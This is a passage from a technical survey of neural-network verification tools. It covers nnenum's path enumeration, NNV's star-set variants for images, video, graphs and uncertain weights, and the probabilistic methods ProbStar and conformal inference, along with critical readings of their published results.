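The choice of neuron to split affects how many stars the program uses. If it had split on z₁ first, the bound for the half with z₁ ≥ 0 would have been 0.5 + α₁ + α₂ + (1 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂), which is 3.5 at (1, 1). That is no better than before the split, because the error at this point comes entirely from the second neuron. The program would have had to split that half again and use three stars to prove y ≤ 3.4.

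Simple refinement of this kind can be slower than full enumeration. According to *nnenum*, applying it directly to neural networks reduces performance because over-approximation errors cascade from layer to layer. An over-approximation started from an early layer is therefore almost certain to fail, which wastes the time spent on it. An exact search that ends with N stars makes N − 1 splits. In the worst case, refinement makes the same splits and also runs N − 1 unsuccessful over-approximations, each through all the remaining layers.

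In his slides, Bak identifies choosing between splitting and over-approximating as the main difficulty, since neither is always better. Most of the 2021 paper describes optimizations that make combining the two worthwhile. nnenum already used these optimizations when it won on the ACAS Xu networks in the 2020 competition, where six tools submitted results on 186 cases.

### Later changes

According to Bak's project page, *nnenum*, the program reads networks in the standard ONNX format and passes star sets through any linear layer that the ONNX software can run, including convolutions. In 2023 the program gained bounds similar to those of CROWN, a form of bound propagation that needs no LP. It can also use Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, instead of the free solver GLPK. Bak and colleagues had suspected in 2020 that GLPK put their program at a disadvantage against tools that used Gurobi.

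The changes in 2026 were sparse convolutions and support for some residual connections. A convolution combines only neighboring pixels, so most entries of its weight matrix are zero, and a sparse format stores only the nonzero ones. A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. In the exact search, this addition is easy with star sets because both sets use the same predicate variables. The program adds the two centers and the two generator matrices and keeps the later star's constraints.

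nnenum still runs without a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues list it as one of only three among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition whose developers chose a machine without one.

### Comparing two networks

Path enumeration can also check whether two networks behave alike, such as a large network and a compressed version of it. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, define two networks as ε-equivalent on an input set if their outputs never differ by ε or more. They also consider a weaker condition for classifiers, that both networks always give the highest score to the same label. They prove that finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete, as is finding a violation of a single network's property.

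Teuber and colleagues send the star through the first network. For each star that comes out, they take the original input star, add the constraints the first network produced, and send the result through the second network. This avoids joining the two networks into one, which would make the weight matrices needlessly large. Both networks are linear on the set of inputs that satisfy the final constraints, so the difference between their outputs is also a star set. Its center is the difference of the two centers, and its generators are the differences of the generators.

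Suppose we replace the two-neuron network with a single neuron, y′ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5). Each star's name again gives the signs of z₁ and z₂.

| Star of the first network | y | Behavior of the new neuron | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | 0.5 + 2α₁ | always active | 0 |
| +− | 0.5 + α₁ + α₂ | unstable, so the star splits | 1.25 |
| −+ | α₁ − α₂ | unstable, so the star splits | 0.75 |
| −− | 0 | always inactive | 0 |

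This produces six stars. The largest difference between the two networks' outputs is 1.25, at the input (−0.25, 1), so the networks are ε-equivalent for every ε above 1.25 and for no ε below it.

The number of stars is a greater problem with two networks than with one, because neurons in both can split them. The first version by Teuber and colleagues took 54,390 seconds on nine test cases, even with nnenum's zonotope filter. They then replaced some splits with over-approximations, as Bak had done, using a zonotope with one extra dimension per neuron. The final version was faster than an earlier mixed-integer programming method on four of five sets of ε-equivalence tests. It was also better at finding counterexamples.

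It is a poor choice, however, when the second network is a copy of the first with its weights rounded to fewer digits. Corresponding neurons then switch at almost the same place, and the program cuts off the thin sliver of the input set between the two boundaries. These slivers take extra time to process and can make the LP solver give wrong answers. For this case, Teuber and colleagues recommend a tool that tracks the differences between the weights directly.

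### When the LP solver is wrong

The correctness arguments for enumeration and refinement assume exact arithmetic, but nnenum solves its LPs in floating point. LP solvers usually accept a solution that violates the constraints by around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, and they may report that a very thin set is empty. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding errors, mainly because they had no fast LP solver that rounds outward, so that its bounds are never too tight. Reluplex, Marabou, ERAN and NNV have the same weakness. Some tools based on intervals or zonotopes do round outward, which is easier because they only add and multiply.

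Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −10⁻⁹ to 1 and the solver returns 0 as the minimum. nnenum then treats the neuron as always active and passes on values as low as −10⁻⁹ where the true output is 0. This error is tiny, although later layers can magnify it. Wrongly finding an LP infeasible is more dangerous. At the output, nnenum solves an LP to check whether each star overlaps the unsafe region. If the only violations lie in a very thin overlap and the solver finds no solution, nnenum discards them and returns "holds" for a false property, even though the method is sound in theory.

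Networks with rounded weights produce many such slivers. If a neuron in one network switches at x = 0.1 and its counterpart switches at x = 0.1000001, the piece between them is 10⁻⁷ wide, about as large as the solver's tolerance. Teuber and colleagues therefore use 64-bit numbers and discard a piece as empty only after a solver using exact fractions confirms it. They say this avoids most numerical problems. It can't avoid all of them, because the centers and generators come from floating-point multiplications, so the exact solver may be given a slightly wrong problem.

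Violations are easier to check than proofs, since anyone can run the network on the reported input. But Ladner and colleagues explain in their report on the 2026 competition that the organizers in earlier years accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs.

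Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of the ONNX software and check the output. If the output reaches the unsafe region only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claim to have proven the property. The organizers' run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its result can differ from that of the ideal network the verifiers analyze. For an output close enough to the boundary, the verdict depends on the software that runs the network.

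## Star sets for images, video, graphs and uncertain weights

The star-set method requires neither vectors nor fixed weights, although every example so far has had both. Affine maps and intersections only need points that a program can add together and multiply by a number, such as images, videos and tables of measurements from a power grid.

Tumlin and colleagues organized NNV3 around this fact. They define a star set over any space of *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers with any number of axes. The only change to the definition is that the center and generators are tensors of the same shape instead of vectors. A vector has one axis, a color image has three (height, width and color channel), and a video has a fourth for the frames. To support a new kind of data, a developer picks the shape and writes code that applies the new layers to the center and generators. The code for constraints,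 LPs and triangle relaxations stays the same.

| Member of the family | Points in the set | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Star | vectors | input numbers |
| ImageStar | images | pixels |
| VolumeStar | videos or 3D scans | pixels in every frame or slice |
| GraphStar | tables of node and edge features | values at the nodes and along the edges |
| ModelStar | outputs of a layer | the layer's weights |

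### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. Each output pixel is the weighted sum of the pixels under the filter, plus a bias. This is an affine map, so it could be computed with one large matrix. For the first layer of VGG19, an image classifier, that matrix would have about 480 billion entries, nearly all zero. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues avoid building it. An *ImageStar* stores its center and generators as images, and NNV applies the ordinary convolution to each, adding the bias only for the center.

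In a small example adapted from theirs, the corner of a gray image has pixels 0 and 4 + α in its first row and 2 and 3 in its second, where α lies between −2 and 2. The center image has a 4 in the uncertain position, and the only generator has a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. The filter has weights 1 and 1 in its first row and −1 and 0 in its second, and the bias is −1. Applying the filter and bias to the center image gives 0 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. Applying the filter without the bias to the generator gives 1, so the output pixel is 1 + α.

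Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing each small block with its average. It is also affine and turns the same block into 2.25 + 0.25α. Batch normalization is affine too, since it shifts and scales each channel by amounts that are fixed after training.

Max pooling replaces each block with its largest pixel, and which pixel is largest can depend on α. In the example, 4 + α is never below 2, so only 4 + α and 3 can be the maximum. The maximum is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 when α ≤ −1. The exact method splits the star at α = −1, just as it splits at an unstable neuron. A block of four pixels can have four candidates for the maximum, so in the worst case each output pixel multiplies the number of stars by four.

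The approximate method adds a predicate variable β for the maximum, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6, where 6 is the highest value any pixel in the block can reach. Because this upper limit is constant, β can be as high as 6 at α = −2, where the true maximum is 3. A sloping limit, like the upper side of the ReLU triangle, would be tighter. For example, β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α is also valid and limits β to 3 at α = −2.

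### Large networks and small input sets

Tran and colleagues tested ImageStar on VGG16 and VGG19, which sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They attacked 20 photographs of bell peppers with DeepFool, which searches for a small change that makes a network misclassify an image. They then checked input sets that were short segments of the straight line from each photograph to its attacked version. Each segment started 96, 97 or 98 percent of the way along and covered 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the line.

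With approximate stars, NNV proved that VGG16 still recognizes the pepper in 17 of the 20 cases at every setting. On VGG19, it proved all 20 cases at 96 and 97 percent and 19 at 98 percent. The reported times ranged from 314 to 339 seconds per setting. NNV's version of DeepPoly proved the same numbers of cases, usually in about the same time, but it took 885 seconds at one setting.

They also compared exact and approximate stars on one photograph. On VGG16, both methods took about a minute at every point on the line. The table gives the VGG19 results for the longer segment, 2 × 10⁻⁷.

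| Position on the line | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | holds, 1,770 s | holds, 197 s |
| 80% | holds, 175 s | holds, 201 s |
| 97% | holds, 122 s | holds, 107 s |
| 98% | violated, 205 s | unknown, 107 s |

The violation was an image that VGG19 took for a strawberry.

These input sets are tiny. Each is a line segment with one predicate variable, so the pixels can't vary independently. Covering the line up to 98 percent would take about five million of the longer segments, or nine years at a minute each, and would still not cover any image off the line. Tran and colleagues similarly wrote that the size of the input set affects verification more than anything else, and that every method, including theirs, handles large networks only for small input sets. Memory is one reason. If 100 neurons in the first ReLU layer of VGG19 are unstable, the next convolution receives a star with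 100 new generators, each as large as the layer's output, and together they take about 2.4 gigabytes.

The networks were much smaller when pixels varied independently. On three networks that read handwritten digits, Tran and colleagues darkened the brightest pixels of 100 images almost to black and let each darkened pixel vary within a small range. In the hardest setting, about 25 pixels varied, each by at most four of 255 gray levels. ImageStar verified 71, 88 and 99 images on the small, medium and large networks. NNV's version of DeepPoly verified 65 on the small network and 38 on the medium one, and ran out of memory on the large one. NNV's version of the zonotope method verified none on any network.

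ImageStar's advantage was smaller against ERAN, which includes the original zonotope method DeepZ and had been tuned by its own developers. In the hardest setting on another network, ImageStar verified 46 of 48 color images in 468 seconds, while ERAN verified 44 in 129 seconds.

### Segmentation, sequences and video

NNV 2.0 added support for three types of network in 2023. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so it must enlarge its internal image to the original size, partly with transposed convolutions, which are also affine. A recurrent network reads a sequence and passes its internal state from each step to the next. NNV 2.0 verified such networks for sequences of a fixed length. A *neural ordinary differential equation* replaces a stack of layers with a differential equation, and its output is the state the equation reaches after a fixed time. Star sets were first used on differential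 equations, and if the equation is linear, superposition moves the set as it did in the car example.

NNV3 supports video and sequences whose length varies within limits. *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* introduced VolumeStar, the star set used for video. Many video networks use 3D convolutions, whose filters cover several consecutive frames as well as neighboring pixels. These convolutions are also affine, and they suit medical scans, where the extra axis is depth.

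Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits. Every pixel in every frame could change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255, with a 30-minute limit per case. VolumeStar proved 7 of the 10 videos robust at every size, in 36 to 38 seconds on average, and returned "unknown" for the other three. The count did not fall as the permitted change tripled, so the test doesn't show how much noise the seven videos can withstand. The three failures must have a cause already present at the smallest size, such as the network barely classifying those videos correctly.

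Four frames is a very short video, and longer ones need much more memory. If every pixel can vary, the star needs one generator per pixel per frame, and each generator is as large as the whole video, so memory grows with the square of the video's length. Four gray frames of 28 by 28 pixels need 3,136 generators, which take about 80 megabytes. Sixteen color frames of 112 by 112 pixels would need about 2.9 terabytes if the program stored every generator in full. NNV3 accepts the layers of larger video networks such as C3D, but this does not make it practical to verify them against noise in every pixel.

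The earlier paper *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) computes upper and lower bounds on the largest safe change for networks that combine image convolutions with recurrent layers. It perturbs the estimated motion between frames, so its bounds aren't comparable with VolumeStar's. In *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (2026), Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio criticize the usual noise model for video because it assumes an attacker can alter every frame. The VolumeStar test uses this model, but star sets don't require it. If only one known frame can change, the other frames need no generators, so the star is smaller. If the attacker can choose which frame to change, one star per frame is enough.

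### Graphs

A *graph neural network* works on data attached to the nodes and edges of a graph. In a power grid, the nodes are buses, where generators and consumers connect, and the edges are transmission lines. Engineers train these networks as fast substitutes for numerical solvers, for example to predict the voltage at each bus from the power that enters and leaves the grid. In every layer, each node combines its own features with those of its neighbors.

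Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, verify two kinds of layer. A graph convolution computes σ(AHW), where each row of H contains one node's features, A is a matrix fixed by the graph that takes weighted sums over neighbors, and W is the weight matrix. Since A and W are fixed, AHW is affine in H. A GINE layer also reads the edge features. Node v receives

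z_v = Σ (h_u + e_uv·W_e + b),

where the sum runs over its neighbors u and v itself, h_u is the neighbor's feature vector, and e_uv is the feature vector of the connecting edge. A small ReLU network then processes z_v.

The layer adds edge features to node features and never multiplies the two, so z_v is affine in both together. A *GraphStar* therefore has one star for the nodes and one for the edges, and the star for z_v has the generators of both. Each later layer adds the edge generators again with new predicate variables, so from the second layer on, the star also includes impossible cases where a transmission line has different values in different layers. The result is looser but still sound.

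In a network with K layers, the prediction for a node depends only on nodes at most K steps away. For predictions about single nodes, the program can therefore analyze only that part of the graph.

The description of the input set raises a more serious question. According to the paper, the star has one generator for each perturbed feature, shared by all the nodes. If the program works this way, a single predicate variable raises or lowers the active power at every bus together. Independent errors at 24 buses would need 24 generators for that feature. With one generator, the set is only a line segment through the 24-dimensional box that the stated noise limit allows, so a proof for it doesn't cover errors that raise the value at one bus and lower it at another.

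The power-grid test in the NNV3 paper uses a standard model grid with 24 buses. Tumlin and colleagues tested ten grid states for each of three kinds of graph network, letting active and reactive power vary by 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². The property limits the predicted voltage at each bus. They plot the share of buses proven safe and the time per grid state, but don't separate proven violations from unknown results. They present the test as a demonstration that the method is feasible, not a study of how it scales, and say that its running time depends on the size of the graph and the depth of the network.

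The GraphStar paper covers power grids of up to 118 buses and networks that predict the cheapest way to run a grid or whether a failure will spread. On two collections of protein graphs, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues report proofs at noise levels where CORA, another reachability toolbox, proves nothing. Part of that advantage could come from GraphStar's smaller input sets, if CORA's sets let every node vary independently.

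### Fairness

FairNNV uses ordinary star sets to verify fairness. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person's prediction stay the same when only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, changes. *Individual fairness* requires that it stay the same even when the other features also vary by up to ε, so that similar people get the same decision. The *Verified Fairness score* is the percentage of sampled people for whom NNV proves the property.

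Tumlin and colleagues tested two networks trained on Adult Census, a standard dataset for predicting income. The small network has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has a single hidden layer of 50.

| ε | Small network: score | Time per person | Medium network: score | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sensitive attribute only) | 89% | 0.8 s | 87% | 0.7 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.9 s | 86% | 2.6 s |
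| 0.03 | 81% | 1.4 s | 82% | 10.1 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2 s | 71% | 21.8 s |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.4 s | 50% | 39.7 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.5 s | 27% | 98.7 s |

Some of the fall is unavoidable, because any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer has a boundary between its two answers, and more people are within ε of that boundary as ε grows. At ε = 0.1, a low score may mean only that many people are close to the boundary. A network that gives everyone the same answer would score 100 percent, so the score makes sense only alongside the network's accuracy.

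The first row is also an easy case. If the sensitive attribute has only two values and nothing else changes, running the network on both inputs gives the answer without a verifier. NNV is useful from ε = 0.01 on, where the inputs form a continuum. Verification time then grows quickly, even for a network of 50 neurons. FairNNV doesn't yet cover group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups, such as how often men and women get a loan.

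### Uncertain weights

A deployed network's weights can differ from the trained ones. Engineers round them to save memory, analog chips store them imprecisely, and hardware faults or attacks can flip bits. ModelStar gives each affected weight an interval and checks whether the network stays correct for every combination of values in those intervals.

Suppose a neuron has weights 1 and −1 and receives the inputs 2 and 3, so its output is −1. If the weights become 1 + α₁ and −1 + α₂, with each error between −0.1 and 0.1, the output becomes

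(1 + α₁)·2 + (−1 + α₂)·3 = −1 + 2α₁ + 3α₂.

This is a star with the weight errors as predicate variables and the inputs as generators. It ranges from −1.5 to −0.5. In *ModelStar* (2026), Zubair, Johnson and colleagues prove that for a single input and one perturbed layer, such a star describes the layer's output exactly. The final result can still be imprecise because the later ReLU layers use the approximate method.

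The result is no longer exact when a second layer is perturbed. If the output goes directly to another neuron with weight 2 + γ, where γ is also between −0.1 and 0.1, the result is (2 + γ)(−1 + 2α₁ + 3α₂). This contains products such as γα₁, which no star can represent. ModelStar replaces all the products for one neuron with a single new variable, here between −0.05 and 0.05. The computed range is −3.15 to −0.85, while the true range is −3.15 to −0.95. Such products also appear if the input varies too, so exactness also requires a fixed input.

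One variable per weight would be too many. The first layer of the digit network that Zubair and colleagues tested has 802,816 weights but only 1,024 neurons. In a fully connected layer, each weight affects one neuron, so ModelStar can merge all the errors of a neuron into one variable without losing precision. In the example, 2α₁ + 3α₂ becomes a single variable between −0.5 and 0.5. In a convolution, each filter weight affects many output pixels, and merging loses the connection between those pixels. ModelStar was also tested on a network with five convolutional layers. In the first two layers, where it did not merge errors, it proved all 20 test images safe for errors of up to about 0.5 percent and 0.2 percent, respectively. In the other three, where it did, the limit was between 0.03 and 0.05 percent. All of ModelStar's error sizes are relative to the difference between the layer's largest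 and smallest weights.

The main comparison in the NNV3 paper uses a network with five hidden layers and 100 images of digits. When every weight in the fourth layer could shift by 0.2 percent, ModelStar proved that 69 images keep their correct label. Certificated-Robust, a 2020 method that also bounds the effect of weight errors, proved this for 13. Each method leaves its remaining images undecided. In earlier, larger experiments by Zubair and colleagues, ModelStar verified 189 of 200 images and Certificated-Robust verified 52 when the first layer could shift by 0.03 percent. Their version of Certificated-Robust, which they wrote because they could not find the original code, was faster than ModelStar on the later layers.

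An error of 0.2 percent matches the rounding of weights to 8 bits, as VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)* explains. The comparison perturbs one layer at a time, whereas engineers compressing a network usually round all its layers, so the same page goes too far in concluding that the existing results already capture robustness to this kind of compression. Zubair and colleagues also perturbed two layers of the digit network at a time. They tested the third and fifth layers with errors of up to 0.2 percent, but the other two pairs only up to 0.03 and 0.08 percent. With the third and fourth layers perturbed, ModelStar proved all 200 images at some error sizes where Certificated-Robust proved none. ModelStar also doesn't model the rounding that occurs during computation if the chip uses low-precision arithmetic throughout.

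VGG19 is close to the limit of what ModelStar can handle. Its first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights. With errors of 0.01 percent in those weights, ModelStar verified 15 of 20 photographs and Certificated-Robust verified 8. With errors of 1 percent, ModelStar took two hours per photograph on a 64-core machine. Zubair and colleagues did not perturb the convolutional layers, because the LPs in the layers after them would have needed too much time and memory.

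### Attention layers

NNV3 doesn't handle attention, the central operation in transformers, which include current language models and many image classifiers. An attention layer computes scores by multiplying pairs of vectors that both depend on the input, then uses these scores to weight a third set of vectors. The product of 1 + α₁ and 2 + α₂, for example, contains the nonlinear term α₁α₂, so the problem that arises in ModelStar's second perturbed layer occurs in every attention layer, even when the network's weights are exact. The softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights, is curved and also needs a relaxation.

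In April 2026, VeriVITAL's *NNV* site listed vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, among the supported networks. But the group's NNV3 paper from September, by Tumlin and colleagues, includes no attention layer in its feature list and lists attention and autoregressive networks (those that generate their output one piece at a time) as not yet supported. According to the paper, work on extending the tool to transformers has already started. The paper is newer and more specific, so the site's entry probably refers to partial or planned support.

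## Probabilistic verdicts: ProbStar and conformal inference

A sound verifier checks whether any input in a set violates a property, however unlikely that input is. When the inputs follow a known distribution, such as sensor noise around a measured value, an engineer may instead want to know how probable a violation is. ProbStar, a variant of the star set from Hoang-Dung Tran's group, handles this case, and in its exact form it covers every input in the set. When the network is too large to analyze, the engineer may want to know what probabilistic guarantee a limited number of test runs can give. NNV's conformal mode handles this case by relying on samples.

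### Star sets with a probability distribution

*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a *ProbStar* as a star set whose predicate variables follow a multivariate normal distribution, restricted to the values that satisfy Pα ≤ q. Affine maps and splits work as they do for ordinary star sets. The probability of a ProbStar is the probability that a random α satisfies its constraints. Exact analysis cuts the input set into pieces that overlap only on their boundaries, which have probability zero, so the probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of the unsafe parts of all output stars.

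In the two-neuron network, outputs of 2 or more were unsafe, and the inputs that cause them filled about 13 percent of the input square. Suppose each input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3, so that −1 and 1 are three standard deviations from the mean. The unsafe inputs are near the edge of the square, where the density is low. Those on star ++ have a probability of 1.08 percent and those on +− only 0.02 percent, for a total of 1.1 percent. Inputs outside the square, which the analysis doesn't cover, have a probability of 0.5 percent, so the probability of an unsafe output over all possible inputs is between 1.1 and 1.6 percent.

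These integrals have no simple formula in general, so programs compute them numerically. "Exact" here means that the analysis leaves out no star.

To save time, the program can discard any star whose probability is below a threshold and keep a running total of the discarded probability. It computes the lower bound on the violation probability by counting every discarded star as safe, and the upper bound by counting every one as unsafe. In the example, a threshold of 10 percent removes the stars −+ and −−, which have a probability of about 7 percent each. The bounds become 1.1 percent and about 15 percent. The lower bound equals the true probability, because neither discarded star reaches an output of 2, but the program can't establish that without following them to the output.

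### StarV's measurements

Tran and colleagues implemented ProbStar in StarV, a Python tool that supports networks with ReLU and other piecewise linear activations. They ran StarV on ACAS Xu networks that violate φ2, φ3 or φ4. It answered 90 queries in about 24 hours on 16 cores, and single queries took from 5 seconds to 2 hours. The table shows two of the networks, with and without a threshold.

| Property and network | Threshold | Output stars | Probability of violation | Seconds |
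|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2, network 1-6 | none | 376,352 | 0.0000091 | 1,287 |
| φ2, network 1-6 | 0.00001 | 4,874 | 0.0000039 to 0.054 | 228 |
| φ3, network 1-7 | none | 500 | 0.9866 | 7.5 |
| φ3, network 1-7 | 0.00001 | 190 | 0.9850 to 0.9853 | 6.6 |

An ordinary verifier returns "violated" for both networks, although only about nine inputs in a million break φ2 on network 1-6, while every input breaks φ3 on network 1-7. The violation probability on network 1-7 is 0.9866, which equals the probability of the entire input set (five input variables, each within three standard deviations of its mean). This supports the view that φ3 was never meant for that network.

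The threshold made the φ2 query more than five times faster, but the upper bound is about 6,000 times the exact value. Each discarded star has a probability below 0.00001, so a gap that wide requires more than 5,000 of them. For φ3, the upper bound is below the exact value, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

Tran and colleagues also estimated the probabilities by running the networks on ten million random inputs. For φ2 they got 0.0000004, or four violations, while the exact figure implies about 90. Chance can't explain a gap that large, and they offer no explanation. The two φ2 calculations therefore need a third check before anyone relies on either.

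On the same φ2 query, nnenum found a single counterexample in 1.6 seconds, while NNV's exact method took 13,740 seconds.

StarV also verifies ordinary properties without probabilities, and it can save memory by using a form of the ImageStar that stores only nonzero entries. On the VGG16 classifier and a photograph of corn, StarV proved robustness when 200, 400, 1,000 and 3,000 pixels could each change by only a thousandth of a gray level, taking from 11 minutes to just over two hours. nnenum proved the two smaller cases in slightly more time, and NNV ran out of memory on all four.

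### Properties that extend over time

ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL) lets a user write requirements about a sequence of time steps using the operators "always" and "eventually". StarV represents the system's behavior as one ProbStar per step. All the steps share the same predicate variables α, so a requirement on the whole sequence becomes a set of linear constraints on α.

Suppose a quantity equals α₁ at step 1 and α₁ + α₂ at step 2. It always stays at or below 1 if α₁ ≤ 1 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, so the probability of meeting this requirement is that of a single region. It eventually reaches 1 if α₁ ≥ 1 or α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1. These two regions overlap, so adding their probabilities would count the overlap twice. StarV's exact algorithm computes the probability of their union, and a faster algorithm computes only lower and upper bounds on it.

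Tran and colleagues tested StarV on a learned cruise controller and compared it with NeuroSymbolic, an earlier method that computes the margin by which a requirement holds. Over 50 time steps, StarV took 29 seconds and NeuroSymbolic took 357. StarV gave a probability of 0.9512 at every horizon from 10 to 50 steps, while NeuroSymbolic found a positive margin throughout, which means no violation. If both are right, the remaining 5 percent is probably the share of the distribution outside the initial set.

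### Conformal inference in NNV

ProbStar must still follow stars through the network, so it doesn't help when there are too many. Segmentation networks are the extreme case. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, is the work behind NNV's conformal mode. It reports that a segmentation network for street scenes from the CamVid dataset produces 8,294,400 output values per image.

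The mode relies on *conformal inference*, a statistical method based on ranking. If someone draws ten numbers independently from the same continuous distribution, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the largest, whatever the distribution. The largest of the first nine is therefore an upper limit for the tenth with 90 percent probability. NNV applies this method to the errors of a small substitute network, called a *surrogate*.

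1. NNV draws random inputs from the input set, using a chosen distribution, and runs the large network f on them.
2. It trains the surrogate g to imitate f on these inputs. According to VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup*, g is either linear or a ReLU network.
3. It computes the surrogate's reachable set with ordinary star sets.
4. It draws fresh inputs, the *calibration set*, and computes the error q(x) = f(x) − g(x) for each. The error's score is R = max over k of |q_k(x) − c_k| / τ_k, where k runs over the outputs and the constants c_k and τ_k are the center and scale of the errors in the training data.
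5. It sorts the *m* scores and picks the one at rank ℓ, near the top. It then adds a box to the surrogate's set, with center c_k and half-width τ_k·R_ℓ for output k.

The enlarged set is again a star set, so NNV checks it against the unsafe region in the usual way. The guarantee holds even with a poor surrogate, but the surrogate's large errors produce a large box, which makes an "unknown" result more likely.

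NNV uses a surrogate instead of putting a box directly around the sampled outputs. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* gives two reasons for this. A box fits the true shape of the outputs badly in high dimensions, and the surrogate's errors are usually much smaller than the outputs. When there are millions of outputs, NNV first reduces them to a few main directions and trains the surrogate on those.

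### What 9,230 samples guarantee

The guarantee has two levels because the calibration set is itself random, and an unlucky draw gives a box that is too small. *Coverage* is the probability that a new input from the sampling distribution has its output inside the set. *Confidence* is the probability that the calibration draw was good enough for the coverage to reach the stated level. For a coverage of 1 − ε, the confidence is

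1 − betacdf₁₋ε(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ),

where betacdf is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution.

The 2026 test by Tumlin and colleagues required coverage and confidence of 0.999 each and used 9,230 calibration samples. These numbers are consistent with a box based on the second-largest score (ℓ = 9,229). Such a box has coverage below 0.999 only if at most one calibration sample falls among the worst 0.1 percent of all possible errors, where about nine would fall on average. The chance of none is 0.999⁹²³⁰, or about 0.000098, and the chance of exactly one is about 0.000902. These add up to just under 0.001, so the confidence is just over 0.999. With one sample fewer, the confidence would be just under 0.999.

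Higher coverage requires many more samples.

| Calibration samples | Score that sets the box | Coverage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,230 | second largest | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | second largest | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| 200,000 | third largest | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

Tumlin and colleagues applied the mode to TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, using a VNN-COMP 2023 benchmark. In what they call a feasibility demonstration, they picked three of the 72 instances at random, each with a permitted change of 1/255. NNV returned "holds" for all three, in 111 to 132 seconds each on a computer with a GPU. This shows that the pipeline runs on a network of this size, but three successes are little evidence of how often it would return "unknown" on the other 69. Memory is one possible obstacle, because the box adds a generator for every output and each output constraint needs an LP over the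 enlarged set.

### Why the verdict is not a proof

The computed set can leave out outputs that the network produces. For example, three ReLU neurons are enough to build a network with one input between 0 and 1 whose output is 0 everywhere except on an interval of width 0.0001, where it rises to 1 and falls back. Suppose the property to verify is that the output stays below 0.5. If NNV samples inputs uniformly, there is a 40 percent chance that none of the 9,230 calibration samples lands on the spike. A surrogate that always outputs 0 then has no measured error, and NNV reports that the property holds unless its initial random search for counterexamples hits the spike. The guarantee is still correct, because a random input lands on the spike with probability 0.0001. The exact star method would find the violation after a few splits.

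When a network has many inputs, random samples can miss most of the outputs an adversary can reach. Take a network that adds up 10,000 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Sums of uniformly random inputs have a standard deviation of about 58, so 9,230 samples would rarely produce a sum much beyond 220. An adversary who sets every input to 1 gets 10,000. A box around the sampled outputs would miss nearly all of the range from −10,000 to 10,000. The surrogate helps because NNV computes the surrogate's reachable set over every input, so a linear surrogate that matched the network would give the full range. But NNV measures the surrogate's errors only on samples, so it misses errors that appear only near the corners of the input set.

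A newer version loses this advantage. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) found in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* that the trained surrogate can be inaccurate, that training becomes infeasible when many pixels vary, and that NNV then runs out of time or memory on the surrogate. They replace the surrogate with a *clipping block*, which encloses sampled outputs in a convex region and moves any output outside the region back to it. This needs no training and lets the whole image vary. However, the region depends entirely on the samples, so it would miss the adversary's output in the example with 10,000 inputs.

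For a single property, plain random testing gives the same guarantee with fewer runs. If 6,905 random inputs produce no violation, the probability of a violation is below 0.001 with 99.9 percent confidence, by the same binomial calculation. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) compares the two kinds of guarantee. The conformal set is more useful for checking many properties of the same inputs. Because the score takes the maximum over all outputs, one set supports a verdict on every pixel of an image at once, whereas separate tests for each pixel would each add their own chance of error.

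The sampling distribution may also differ from the one in deployment. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) follows the same steps for physical systems, but uses a more robust form of conformal inference to account for differences between the simulator and reality.

### The case for using it anyway

The developers' main argument for the conformal mode is that many networks would otherwise get no verdict. The sound methods' running time depends on the number of unstable neurons, while the conformal mode's depends mainly on how long the network takes to run. Tumlin and colleagues place the conformal mode between exact verification, which gives guarantees but doesn't scale, and testing, which scales but gives no guarantees. But a random test with a fixed sample size does give a guarantee, as the 6,905 runs show.

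VeriVITAL also compares the mode with *randomized smoothing*, the best-known probabilistic method for large networks. Unlike conformal inference, smoothing covers the worst-case input within a given distance, but its guarantee applies to a modified network that adds random noise to its input. The conformal guarantee applies to the original network. Smoothing is therefore the better choice against an attacker, provided the noisy version can be deployed, while conformal inference is better suited to random disturbances with a known distribution.

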